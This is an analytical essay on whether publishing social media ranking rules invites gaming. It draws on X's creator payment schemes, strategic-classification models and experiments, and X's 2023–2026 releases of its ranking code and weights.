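Some creators would provoke people even if they knew nothing about ranking. X began sharing revenue with creators in July 2023, and at first it paid them for adverts that verified users saw among the replies to their posts (MediaPost, *X Ends Ad-Revenue Share For Creators, Focuses On Premium User Payouts*). An argument that brought more people into the replies could therefore earn a creator money directly, whether or not X ranked the feed.

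X has since changed its payment terms repeatedly. Social Media Today quotes its 2024 announcement that it would pay for engagement from Premium users (paying subscribers) and ignore adverts in replies. In early 2026, X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) announced that payment would depend on how often Premium users saw a creator's posts in their home feeds. X more than doubled the money available and said it might pay more for Articles, its long format. It also offered $1 million for the top Article of at least 1,000 words, judged mainly by views in Premium users' home feeds. A creator who switched from short posts to long ones that month might have been responding to the payments rather than the ranking.

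Bier has provided some evidence that payments lead people to game the system. When he joined X, he had a team investigate political trends that looked artificial. The team found no meaningful foreign interference in American policy debates, apart from people in developing countries gaming the revenue scheme. The most divisive replies generally came from home internet connections in the United States. Americans could earn from the scheme too, but many of those people were presumably motivated by anger rather than money.

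On 11 April 2026 (the date given by Impress Watch), Bier announced that X had cut payments to 60% for all aggregators, accounts that mostly repost other people's material. He said that a further cut would follow and that X would next penalise accounts that habitually put "BREAKING" on their posts, but he promised that X would not reduce anyone's reach. If X kept that promise, the cuts were close to a test of how pay alone affects posting, because ranking stayed the same. X could compare how many posts the aggregators made before and after the cuts. A sharp fall would suggest that they had been posting for the money.

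X closed its old payment scheme for creators in September 2026. Mercante (2026) notes in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that the scheme had paid people even for copying others or deliberately making them angry. Under X's *Original Content Rewards Program* (2026), copied and compiled posts earn nothing, and creators may not repeatedly ask for likes, replies or reposts. Each Premium user counts once per post, if at least half of the post was visible in the home feed.

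This removes any direct payment for replies, but it still pays for views, and the ranking determines how many views a post gets. If posts that provoke replies rank higher, provoking people will remain profitable. A rule against asking for replies won't stop this, because an infuriating post can draw replies without asking for them.

Payments also make it harder to measure the effect of disclosure on X. The company released new ranking code in early 2026, at about the time it changed its payments, so any later rise in provocative posts could have come from either change. Researchers could try to separate the two effects by studying political and government organisations, which can't join the new payment scheme but still want reach. The Polish and Spanish parties changed their posts even though they wanted votes rather than a share of Facebook's revenue.

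## Models and experiments on when disclosure does harm

Facebook in 2018 and X in 2026 each told users about ranking around the time they changed something else, so neither case shows the effect of disclosure alone. Researchers have isolated that effect in mathematical models and experiments, mostly about loans, jobs and online shops. Their work tests the usual argument for secrecy, that people who know a rule will game it until it stops working. That can happen, but secrecy can also make a rule less accurate, and some firms would do better by letting people game part of it.

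### A bar everyone can see

Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school selected pupils by counting the books, parents could buy a pile that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce the standard model of gaming. A decision-maker publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Someone with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and weighs the cost against the benefit of the decision:

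choose x′ to maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′)

The decision-maker wants to accept people whose original features deserve it, so it has to choose a rule with their responses in mind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform wants to promote posts that earn at least 10 real comments. Promotion is worth 1 to the author, and a fake comment costs 0.19. An author would buy at most five fakes, for 0.95, because six would cost 1.14. The table shows what authors do if the platform announces a bar of 10 comments or a bar of 15.

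| Real comments | Deserves promotion? | Bar at 10 | Bar at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | No | No promotion | No promotion |
| 5–9 | No | Buys 1 to 5 fakes, gets promotion | No promotion |
| 10–14 | Yes | Gets promotion for free | Buys 1 to 5 fakes, gets promotion |
| 15 or more | Yes | Gets promotion for free | Gets promotion for free |

With the bar at 15 comments, the platform promotes exactly the posts it wanted to. But authors with 10 to 14 real comments now have to add fake ones to get a promotion they had already earned, and an author with 10 spends almost as much on fake comments as the promotion is worth.

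Raising the bar works here only because everyone pays the same price for a fake comment. If a few authors can buy fakes for 0.05 each, they can afford 19, which clears the bar of 15 without a single real comment. To keep out any of these authors who have 9 real comments, the platform would need a bar of 29. Authors who pay the normal price would then need at least 24 real comments to reach it.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a good rule when costs have a simple form, as they do for books or comments. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a locally best rule is intractable in the worst case. A platform with dozens of interacting signals therefore can't count on calculating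 the best rule.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what a spammer would lose by changing each attribute of a message. For example, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of sending the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of those losses were quite wrong.

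### A bar people have to guess

A platform might try to avoid these problems by keeping its ranking rule secret. Hardt and colleagues reject secrecy as "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what happens when a firm prepares for gaming but keeps its rule secret, and people try to infer the rule from what happened to others.

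In the comments example, suppose the platform sets the bar at 15 but tells nobody, and authors compare their results and conclude that it is 14. An author with 10 real comments buys four fakes to reach 14, and an author with 14 buys none. Every good author with 10 to 14 real comments ends up one short, although all of them would have cleared the bar if they had known it. If the authors guess 17 instead, those with 10 or 11 real comments give up because six or seven fakes cost too much, and those with 15 or 16 buy fakes they don't need.

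An error of one comment thus leads to wrong decisions about authors with five different counts, because people who respond to a rule tend to end up right beside it. Ghalme and colleagues measure the damage as the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when they know it

In their model, when secrecy changes a decision, it always turns an acceptance into a rejection. Some of the people affected deserve rejection, so secrecy can correct mistakes as well as cause them, and can even reduce the total. But it can't correct more mistakes than the disclosed rule makes. If the disclosed rule is wrong about 5% of people and secrecy changes the decision for 12%, secrecy corrects mistakes for at most 5% of people and causes new ones for at least 7%. Secrecy is therefore certain to increase total mistakes whenever the share of people whose decision it changes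 is more than twice the disclosed rule's error rate.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They simulated applicants who adjusted six details, such as available credit and use of bank cards, to suit what they believed about the lending rule. When applicants were fully informed, the rule was about as accurate as an ordinary one that nobody gamed. When each applicant had only a few other people's results to learn from, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants missed out on loans they would have got under disclosure. Even with 4,096 results to learn from, accuracy was still about 4 points lower.

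The data included Prosper's social network, so the researchers could work out what users would have learned from their contacts. One woman would have got a loan on her true details. Almost all her contacts had failed to get one, so she formed the wrong idea of the rule, changed her details to fit it, and lost the loan. Applicants guessed the rule better if they had many contacts, including both people who had got loans and people who hadn't. If the same holds for feeds, keeping the ranking secret favours a vlogger whose friends and agent compare view counts over a beginner who knows nobody.

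The price of opacity arises because the firm designs a rule for people who know it and then keeps it secret, so these results don't show that secrecy always backfires. If the platform had kept an ordinary bar of 10 secret and nobody had guessed it, it would have judged everyone correctly, and nobody would have made an effort to meet the bar. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm can still learn a good rule in secret if it knows how people will respond. For a platform, that means knowing its users' folk theories, which differ between creators and change without notice.

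### Why a firm can gain and its users lose

In these models, nothing people do to satisfy a rule makes them better at what it is meant to measure. In practice, some changes do, and Miller and colleagues define these as improvement. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, include both kinds of change in a model of hiring. The firm looks at one feature that causes good work, such as education, and one that is only correlated with talent, such as wearing glasses.

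If the firm keeps its rule secret, applicants know that education matters but can't tell which of many other features the firm uses, so they don't try to fake any of them. If the firm publishes the rule, everyone wears glasses, because they cost almost nothing. Glasses then no longer indicate talent, and applicants can stand out only through education.

In an invented example that meets the model's assumptions, a firm has 100 applicants, half of them talented, and pays a wage of 10. A talented employee produces 16, any other employee produces nothing, and training adds 4. Training costs a talented applicant 4 and anyone else 12. Of the talented applicants, 80% wear glasses, compared with 20% of the others.

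| | Secret rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains | Nobody | The 50 talented applicants |
| Whom the firm hires | 40 talented applicants and 10 others | The 50 talented applicants |
| Firm's profit | 140 | 500 |
| Applicants' wages minus training costs | 500 | 300 |

Under secrecy, a talented applicant has an 80% chance of getting the job without training, which is worth 8 to her on average. Training would guarantee her the job but leave her with only 6, so she doesn't train. After publication, she gets nothing without training, so she trains and ends up with 6. The firm gains because it picks better people and those people are more productive. Both groups of applicants lose, since the talented ones get 6 instead of 8 and the others can no longer get the job because of their glasses.

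Wang and colleagues find that a proxy's strength can be a reason to publish it, because talented applicants who can rely on a hidden proxy have little reason to train. But publication hurts the firm if training costs even talented applicants more than the wage. Nobody trains, the proxy no longer helps, and the firm cannot identify applicants worth hiring. Publication also hurts the firm if training is so cheap that everyone does it anyway, because the firm then loses useful information about applicants and gains nothing.

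The result depends on what would have happened under secrecy. The example has a second stable outcome, in which the firm hires only trained people and the talented applicants train. If that would have happened under secrecy, publication would change nothing. Wang and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the outcome they like best.

They also report a middle range of costs in which the firm and the applicants both gain from publication. That looks doubtful, because in the secret case they use for comparison, the firm already hires everyone who trains, so anyone who would profit from training after publication would have profited from it before. The later version in *Management Science* keeps the main conclusions, that firms can gain and users can lose, and they hold under several extensions of the model.

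A firm could get much the same benefit by openly promising to ignore glasses, but applicants might not believe the promise, because glasses would still be a useful clue and the firm would be tempted to use it. Publication makes the clue worthless, so the firm no longer has that temptation.

For a platform, the equivalent of glasses might be a video length or thumbnail style that good creators happen to favour. If the platform published it, everyone would copy it, and good creators would have to compete on things that viewers value more. This works only if the remaining signals reflect quality. When Facebook announced in 2018 that it would favour discussion, publishers could get comments by starting arguments, so they didn't have to compete on quality.

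### When the platform responds to its own disclosure

Disclosure can also hurt people who don't game anything, because it changes which rule the platform wants to use. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) studies an online shop with two products. Product A is new and earns the platform a higher commission, while product B is familiar. The platform can predict which product suits a customer better, and it decides which she sees first. Some customers always buy the first product they see, while others will look at the second if the small effort seems worthwhile.

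Suppose 100 hurried customers buy whichever product comes first. Product A is worth 1 to 40 of them and nothing to the other 60, but they don't know which group they are in. Product B is worth 0.6 to everyone. If the ordering rule is secret, the platform's preferred outcome is to show everyone A first, which gives the hurried customers a total value of 40.

If the rule is public, the platform can use the order to persuade patient customers, who are willing to look further. It shows A first to all 40 customers it suits and to 40 it doesn't, and shows B first to the other 20. A customer who sees A first now knows it has a 50% chance of suiting her. If looking further reduces the value she gets by 0.1, that chance is just high enough to stop her from moving on to B. The platform sells more of A to patient customers, while 20 of the hurried ones get a product that suits them. The hurried customers'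 total value rises from 40 to 52, and patient customers gain as well.

The platform couldn't do this in secret, because nobody could tell if it went back to showing everyone A first, and it would have an incentive to do so.

Suppose the platform can also attach a "recommended for you" label, again under a public rule. It can then send its message through the label instead of the order. It shows everyone A first and puts the label on B for the 20 customers who would previously have seen B first. The hurried customers buy A regardless of the label, so their total value drops back to 40. Patient customers have to make an effort to reach a product the platform used to show them first, and they too end up only as well off as they were under secrecy. So customers lose the gain from a public ordering rule when the platform also makes its recommendation rule public.

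For hurried customers, both effects reverse when A suits very few people, say 10 in 100. With a public ordering rule, the platform does best by showing B first to a small group that includes all 10, so that patient customers learn that seeing B first is a hint to look at A. Hurried customers in that group buy B, although on average they would be better off with A. A public recommendation rule helps them, because the platform can then give the hint in the label and show A first.

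A feed also has an order and labels, such as Instagram's "From Running". A platform could put its most profitable posts at the top and leave the useful information to a label that viewers scroll past. But scrolling to the next post is easy, so position affects a viewer less than it affects the hurried customer, at least near the top of the feed. The model also assumes that customers fully understand a public rule, but few viewers do.

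### Telling Kenyans how an app judged them

Digital credit apps in Kenya base lending decisions partly on how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated these products and recruited 1,557 people around Nairobi. Each week, the app offered them money for using their phones in a certain way.

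The researchers first paid people for single actions to learn how easy each one was to fake. For each US cent offered per text message, people sent about 25 more texts a week. The same offer per person called during working hours produced only half an extra call. Faking was at least 2.5 times easier for the tenth of participants who found it easiest than for the tenth who found it hardest. The researchers then built a "strategy-robust" rule, which gave less weight to actions that were easy to fake.

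In the main test, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. The ordinary rule added about 0.6 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.4 cents for each outgoing text, and added a little for each text received. The researchers told some participants only the goal, but showed others the rule's weights and gave them a calculator to see how much different behaviour would earn. They ran similar tests for intelligence and overall phone activity.

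The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, compared with what the person should have received.

| Rule | What the app was guessing | Goal only | Weights shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Income | $3.24 | $3.87 |
| Robust | Income | $3.23 | $3.66 |
| Ordinary | All three characteristics | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | All three characteristics | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Across the three characteristics, showing people the weights raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report that transparency raised error by only 8%, because they compare the ordinary rule kept secret with the robust rule made public. But the robust rule had a lower error than the ordinary rule even when both were secret, and publishing it raised its error by 13%.

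The price of opacity was therefore negative in this experiment, even for a rule designed to withstand gaming. One likely reason is that people who knew only the goal were bad at guessing the rule. Each week they made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, while people who saw the weights made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. Those who knew only the goal also couldn't learn from other people's results, unlike the loan applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' simulation.

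The two robust rules also differ in how much they depend on disclosure. A threshold of 15 comments is accurate only if good authors know to raise their comment counts to meet it. The Kenyan rule relied on signals that were harder to fake, and it was almost as accurate as the ordinary rule when nobody had a reason to game it. A platform that copies the Kenyan approach therefore risks less by keeping its rule secret, and less if the rule leaks.

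These figures are rough. The changes in calls and texts were too noisy to rule out chance, and each group in the combined results had only 216 to 252 weekly observations. From the start, phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income between people. The paper is now called *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), and its latest estimates may differ from those of 2020.

### Job interviews

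People may also behave worse because they don't know how an algorithm judges them. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues report eight studies of this in job interviews, including two main experiments and a replication in a more realistic setting. They expected disclosure to reduce both stress and deception, although in theory it could help candidates present themselves dishonestly.

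Candidates felt more stress and were more deceptive when an algorithm evaluated them than when a person did. Explaining the algorithm reduced both to about the level seen with a human evaluator. Explaining what a platform penalises might likewise reduce the disguises people use to avoid shadowbans.

Disclosure improved candidates' behaviour more than it improved the decisions about them, so honest candidates did not get the full benefit. The second main experiment compared interview assessments by people alone, by people who could see an AI score, and by AI alone. Evaluators who saw the score relied on it and discounted their own judgement, although the score did not distinguish honest candidates from deceptive ones.

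The Kenyan participants gamed more after disclosure, whereas the interview candidates deceived less, but their incentives were different. The Kenyan app paid people a known amount for each action, and they had nothing to lose by faking. Interview candidates who understand the process still aren't told how much each lie would gain them, and they may have less to be nervous about. Explaining what a platform values is probably more like the interview, and publishing a table of ranking weights more like the Kenyan calculator.

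### Which conditions feeds meet

The table lists the conditions that matter most in these studies and how far feeds meet them.

| Condition | Likely effect of disclosure | Do feeds meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signals are cheap to fake | Harm | Yes for likes and comments, less so for long watch time by many strangers |
| Some people can fake them far more cheaply than others | Harm | Yes |
| People can already infer the rule from results | Little extra gaming, and help for outsiders | Partly for creators, much less for viewers |
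| The easiest way to score higher also improves quality | Help | Sometimes |
| Users understand what the platform tells them | Stronger effects, good or bad | Rarely |
| The platform earns more from some content than from other content | Either, depending on what it discloses | Yes |

The best argument for caution about disclosure is that some users can fake engagement far more easily than others. A hobbyist has to persuade friends to comment, while the owner of a bot network can produce comments by the thousand. If a platform publishes how much a comment counts in ranking, both learn it, but only the bot owner can do much with it. If everyone could fake equally well, their efforts would largely cancel out.

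Creators in a feed also raise the bar themselves, as they do in the models of competition over clickbait, because they compete for a limited number of places. If one buys five fake comments, the others may need five more to keep their position. In the comments example, by contrast, the platform could choose a bar that restored accuracy.

Faking engagement is less reliable in a feed than in these models, however, because X applies its weights to predictions about each viewer, not to the replies a creator has bought. Knowing the weight on replies therefore helps the creator less than the Kenyan calculator helped the people who had it. Knowing how the platform detects bought replies would help her more, which is a reason to treat disclosing weights and disclosing spam filters separately.

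Secrecy also hides less in feeds than it did in the Kenyan experiment. Creators can learn from years of view counts and thousands of others' posts, whereas the Kenyan participants had a week and a one-line instruction. Professional creators have probably worked out much of what a list of ranking signals would tell them, so publishing it would mainly help beginners catch up. Viewers have far less information, so they would learn more from disclosure, and the music-player experiment suggests they could act on it.

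A platform could estimate the harm before it publishes anything. Björkegren and colleagues used their payments for single actions to predict how much disclosure would cost them. For the income test they predicted at most $0.28 a week, and the actual cost was $0.41. They also asked 177 people, from academics to online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond, and the costs implied by those guesses had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. A platform could pay a sample of creators to raise one signal at a time, including some signals it doesn't use, and see which ones rise without the posts improving. It would have to tell the creators which signals it was testing, but not which ones count in the ranking or by how much.

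## X's publication of its ranking code and weights, 2023 to 2026

X has published more of its ranking algorithm than any other large platform. It first released code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and in August 2026 it added the weights it was using and much more code. Users responded to these releases with advice on how to post, some of it wrong. X has since changed several weights and begun labelling engagement bait. It is much harder to establish whether publishing the weights changed what people post.

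### The first release

On 31 March 2023, Twitter put part of the code for its For You feed on the code-sharing site GitHub. Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". According to Twitter, the algorithm had to cut roughly 500 million tweets a day to a handful for each person.

Outsiders could not do what Musk had promised they could, because Twitter did not release its trained models or the user data behind them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan explained that releasing either would have violated users' privacy. The code also lacked the weights, which engineers adjust often and store separately, so Twitter had to publish them in their own file. Narayanan thought this file was the most important part of the release, because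 no major platform had published its engagement formula before.

The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets by Twitter Blue subscribers by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who didn't. Narayanan warned that doubling a tweet's score doesn't double its reach, and that only Twitter could measure the effect on reach.

Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, corrected a rumour that the released code showed Twitter demoting tweets about Ukraine. The code in question belonged to Spaces, Twitter's audio chat rooms. He also noted that researchers now had to pay about $500,000 a year for the data they would need to test the algorithm, so Twitter had made the algorithm harder to audit even as it released the code.

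### What a reply was worth in 2023

Reports of the 2023 weights differ most on replies. On 1 April, a user named Peter Yang posted a list that gave likes a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies 1, and Social Media Today repeated it to marketers. Messing pointed out that some accounts were presenting search parameters as ranking weights, which is probably where Yang's numbers came from. In the file with the real weights, replies counted far more than likes. Messing read the file's first version and wrote that a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 75 if the tweet's author responded to it.

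Twitter soon revised the file. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that engineers described the earlier weights as left over from when Jack Dorsey was chief executive. The new weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023), which copies the file's definitions, dates the weights to 5 April. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of how X's algorithm spreads false posts, also uses 13.5 for a reply.

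The best figure for a reply after that date is therefore 13.5, which is 27 times the weight of a like and 13.5 times that of a retweet. Journalists were still using the figure of 27 retweets per reply in 2026.

People could misread even the correct list. The list gave a weight of 11 to a "good click", which Landian News explained as a click on a link in the tweet. The file defines a good click as opening the conversation under a tweet and then replying or liking something there. A creator who relied on the news report would have thought that Twitter strongly favoured links.

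### A vulnerability or a design decision?

The release also led to an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2023-29218* describes how attackers could lower an account's reputation score by getting many accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it. According to the entry, people did this in March and April 2023. Twitter disputed that this was a vulnerability, and in June the entry's maintainers added its reply that letting such signals affect ranking was "a conscious design decision".

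Twitter had good reason to count mutes and blocks, which are some of a platform's best information about what viewers dislike. But the design could still be easy to abuse, and the database rated this attack as simple to carry out.

The entry is weak evidence that publishing the code caused the attacks. Twitter released the code on the last day of March, so any attacks earlier that month can't have depended on it. The entry also doesn't name a target or report how much reach anyone lost. The code may mainly have helped people explain a tactic that others were already using.

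### Following the code backwards

Musk said in 2023 that Twitter would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. Over the next two and a half years, the public code received only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines.

They started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code, model or data behind it, setting aside any code that the feed no longer used. They found 13 places where the trail left the release because the working code depended on something X hadn't published. They also graded each component by how much an outsider could learn about it:

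| What X published | What an outsider can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its settings | Exactly what it does | Removing posts older than 48 hours |
| The rule without its live settings | What it does, but not how strongly | The 30 ranking weights, all set to 0 in the public code |
| Only the request to another system | That X makes a decision, but not how | Spam labels from Grok, X's language model |
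| Only a name | Almost nothing | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear |

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate this with a paying subscriber's reply, which X is considering showing to a viewer who doesn't follow them. The public code requires the reply to be less than 48 hours old. It multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving about 56% of the original score, unless X uses different settings in practice. But the original score comes from an unpublished model and unpublished weights. The model uses the subscription as an input, and nobody outside X can tell whether it raises the score. By then, the working code no longer contained explicit multipliers for subscribers.

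X left old code in the release without marking it as old. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to settings in files that the 2025 feed no longer used. Some of those settings had let subscribers' posts skip a check or had filtered out links to competitors. An auditor who didn't trace which code was in use could easily have reported several abandoned rules as current policy.

They also found that Grok could label posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the labels are only for measurement, and nothing in the release uses them for ranking. X could still use them to rank posts in systems it hasn't published.

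### January 2026: new code, no weights

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days and every four weeks after that, with notes on what had changed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the code came out on 20 January, in a new repository. The next update listed in X's description of the code is dated 15 May, nearly four months later.

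The January release contained less about the weights than the 2023 release. X left them out "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said people might wrongly think they could use it for an audit. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because biased data may produce a biased model. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

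The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI raised a similar doubt in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. X was using a new ranking model built on Grok's design, and the institute thought it was unclear what part Grok played in choosing posts.

The 2023 formula multiplied predicted probabilities, as Narayanan and Messing had both explained. Lazzaroni, who studies these systems, also said, mistakenly, that the 2023 algorithm had scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and replies, and that the new one differed by using predictions. Many users made the same mistake in August.

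X users began giving advice on how to post without having the weights. One post, viewed more than 350,000 times, claimed that X would reward people who "conversate". Another recommended video, and a third warned that switching topics reduces reach. Thickstun told Engadget that people couldn't possibly draw these conclusions from what X had released. The threads may have changed how some people posted, but if so, the cause was the fact that X had released code, not what the code contained.

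The May update let outsiders run a small demonstration version of the ranking model. It still contained no weights.

### August 2026: the weights

On 13 August 2026, X published the weights, the code that filters posts and the code for training its ranking model. This made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said people would be "fairly shocked that we are releasing" it. He also said X would consider improvements written by outsiders.

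The fullest list of the weights is in Antipov's (2026) Russian-language *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), which gives the figures in the right-hand column.

| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | Not listed |
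| Quote the post | Not listed | 5 |
| Send it by direct message | Not listed | 5 |
| Copy its link | Not listed | 20 |
| Follow the author | Not listed | 4 |
| Open an external link | Not listed | 0.2 |
| "Not interested", mute, block | −74 for all three together | −43.2, −58.8, −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* describes the change in the weight for replies as a cut from 13.5 to 5. Nobody outside X knows when the weight changed, because the company published no live weights between the two lists. The two numbers are also not quite comparable, since X now uses a different model and counts more actions.

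The weight on replies is sometimes higher than the table shows. JOPR found that X adds 15 to it for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other, which brings it to 20, above the basic weight in 2023. The bonus helps a post in proportion to how likely the viewer is to reply, so friends' posts don't all benefit equally.

The list also gives a small positive weight to a predicted click on an external link, although it is less than half the weight of a like. This is consistent with X's statement that it no longer demotes posts for containing links.

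Other parts of the code could help creators without encouraging them to game the ranking. If several posts by one author compete for places in a viewer's feed, X multiplies the score of the second by 0.625 and that of the third by about 0.44, so a creator who posts eight times in a morning is partly competing with herself. X can also lift a new post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place in some feeds, if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. A beginner whose views rise and then stop might suspect a shadowban when the post has simply reached 1,000 views and lost this boost.

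Viewers can also learn from the code that X may keep a set of scored posts for three minutes and reuse it when they refresh. Someone who taps "not interested", refreshes at once and sees much the same posts could wrongly conclude that the button does nothing.

### Working out a score

Suppose X's model makes the predictions below for one viewer and one post. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out every other action.

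| Action | Weight | Probability | Adds to score | Probability if the viewer is likelier to copy the link | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.010 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.002% | −0.005 |
| **Total** | | | **0.055** | | **0.145** |

If the viewer is ten times as likely to copy the link, the score rises to about 2.6 times its original value. Likes alone would produce the same increase if the predicted chance of a like rose from 5% to 23%. If the viewer and the author follow each other, replies carry a higher weight, which raises the original score from 0.055 to about 0.130.

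Telling everyone to copy the link may not help a creator, because the 0.5% is the model's prediction, and a few friends who copy the link may not change that prediction for strangers.

Reading time could also matter more than the example suggests. X gives a weight of 0.004 to each second it predicts a viewer will spend on a post. If the model's output is in plain seconds, ten seconds would add 0.04, more than the likes or the replies. JOPR cautions that this depends on how X scales the prediction, so it isn't safe to treat seconds and likes as interchangeable.

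### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

The weights apply to one viewer's predicted actions, not to the likes and reports a post has already received. Within a day of the release, people were wrongly claiming that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight.

On 14 August, X's developers added an explanation to the code. According to Antipov, they wrote that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. Without a very large weight, a report would have almost no effect on the score. In the example above, the possibility of a report cancels about a fifth of what the possible like contributes. It would cancel the like's whole contribution only if the model estimated about a 1 in 9,400 chance that the viewer would report the post.

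The explanation also shows that the weights aren't a list of what X values most. X gives large weights to rare actions partly because they are rare, so the weight of 20 for copying a link doesn't mean that X considers it 40 times better than a like. Muting has a larger negative weight than blocking, although blocking is the stronger step.

A real report can still harm a post, because the model may learn from it that similar viewers will dislike the post. X's developers wrote that the algorithm counts a negative reaction this way only if the person saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat, opens the post directly and reports it should therefore have much less effect on ranking. If X applies the rule as described, the rule blocks an easy version of the attack in the 2023 vulnerability entry. Knowing the rule doesn't help attackers much, because they can't easily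 get the post into all their feeds.

X corrected the claim quickly, and anyone could check the correction against the formula. If the formula had been secret, X would have had to ask users to take its word. But the claim also depended on the published weights, because it came from dividing 234 by 0.5.

### Checking for labels

When X released the weights, it also responded to complaints about shadowbans with a new settings page called Under the Hood. The page lets some users download a file showing which labels X applied to their account or posts in the past month. In the announcement quoted by Hutchinson, X presented it as a way for users to check whether the company was holding their posts back. *X is testing a tool* (Bell, 2026) describes it as a test. Antipov reports that X offered it at first to a random selection of accounts at least a year old, and users must also have posted at least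 ten times in the past month.

These labels are hard to notice because X's code applies stricter rules to posts recommended to strangers than to posts from accounts the viewer follows. JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only to posts shown to strangers. One uses a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though it will also catch some innocent posts. A creator whose post gets this label may keep getting likes from followers while new viewers stop arriving.

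The tool can confirm this kind of suspicion, but it can't explain every drop in views. The file contains totals for the month, which may not be enough to identify the post that caused the problem. A post without a label can also rank low if the model predicts that viewers will ignore it or tap "not interested".

### What X kept back

X still withheld some of the code that labels spam. For Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), the programmer Clayton Bax read the part that looks for coordinated spam in replies. A language model suggests which replies are spam, and ordinary code then checks its suggestions. For example, X ignores the result if the model has flagged only one post, or if the person who started the thread has already answered the suspected spammer. If the result passes the checks, X sets the reply's ranking score to zero and gives it a label that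 limits who sees it.

X left the instructions to the language model out of the release to reduce the system's "gameability," according to a note in the code. Withholding them while publishing the weights is reasonable, because a spammer who knew exactly what the detector flags could reword a message until it passed.

X was less careful with the exemptions. Its code shows that this detector doesn't run on threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with high reputation scores or the grey badges that X gives to governments and officials. Spammers can learn from this where to post and what sort of account to buy, although threads by small accounts have few readers. Bax argues that these exemptions are policy decisions and that X should have mentioned them in its announcement. Users could discuss them only because X had published the code.

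Outsiders also don't have the trained model that X uses, only a much smaller one for demonstration. They can calculate a score from invented probabilities, as above, but they can't find out the probabilities for a real post and viewer. They also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes, and several commenters on Slashdot questioned whether it does. The August release supplied the ranking weights, whose absence from the 2025 code was one of the largest gaps that Bekavac and Mayer had found, but it didn't make this check possible.

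### Advice, then new labels

Marketers began turning the weights into advice within days of the August release. On 17 August, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) covered a Business Insider report on how to work within the system. Antipov's headline about copying links appeared the same day. People writing about this release had the actual weights, which the January threads lacked, so their advice could be correct.

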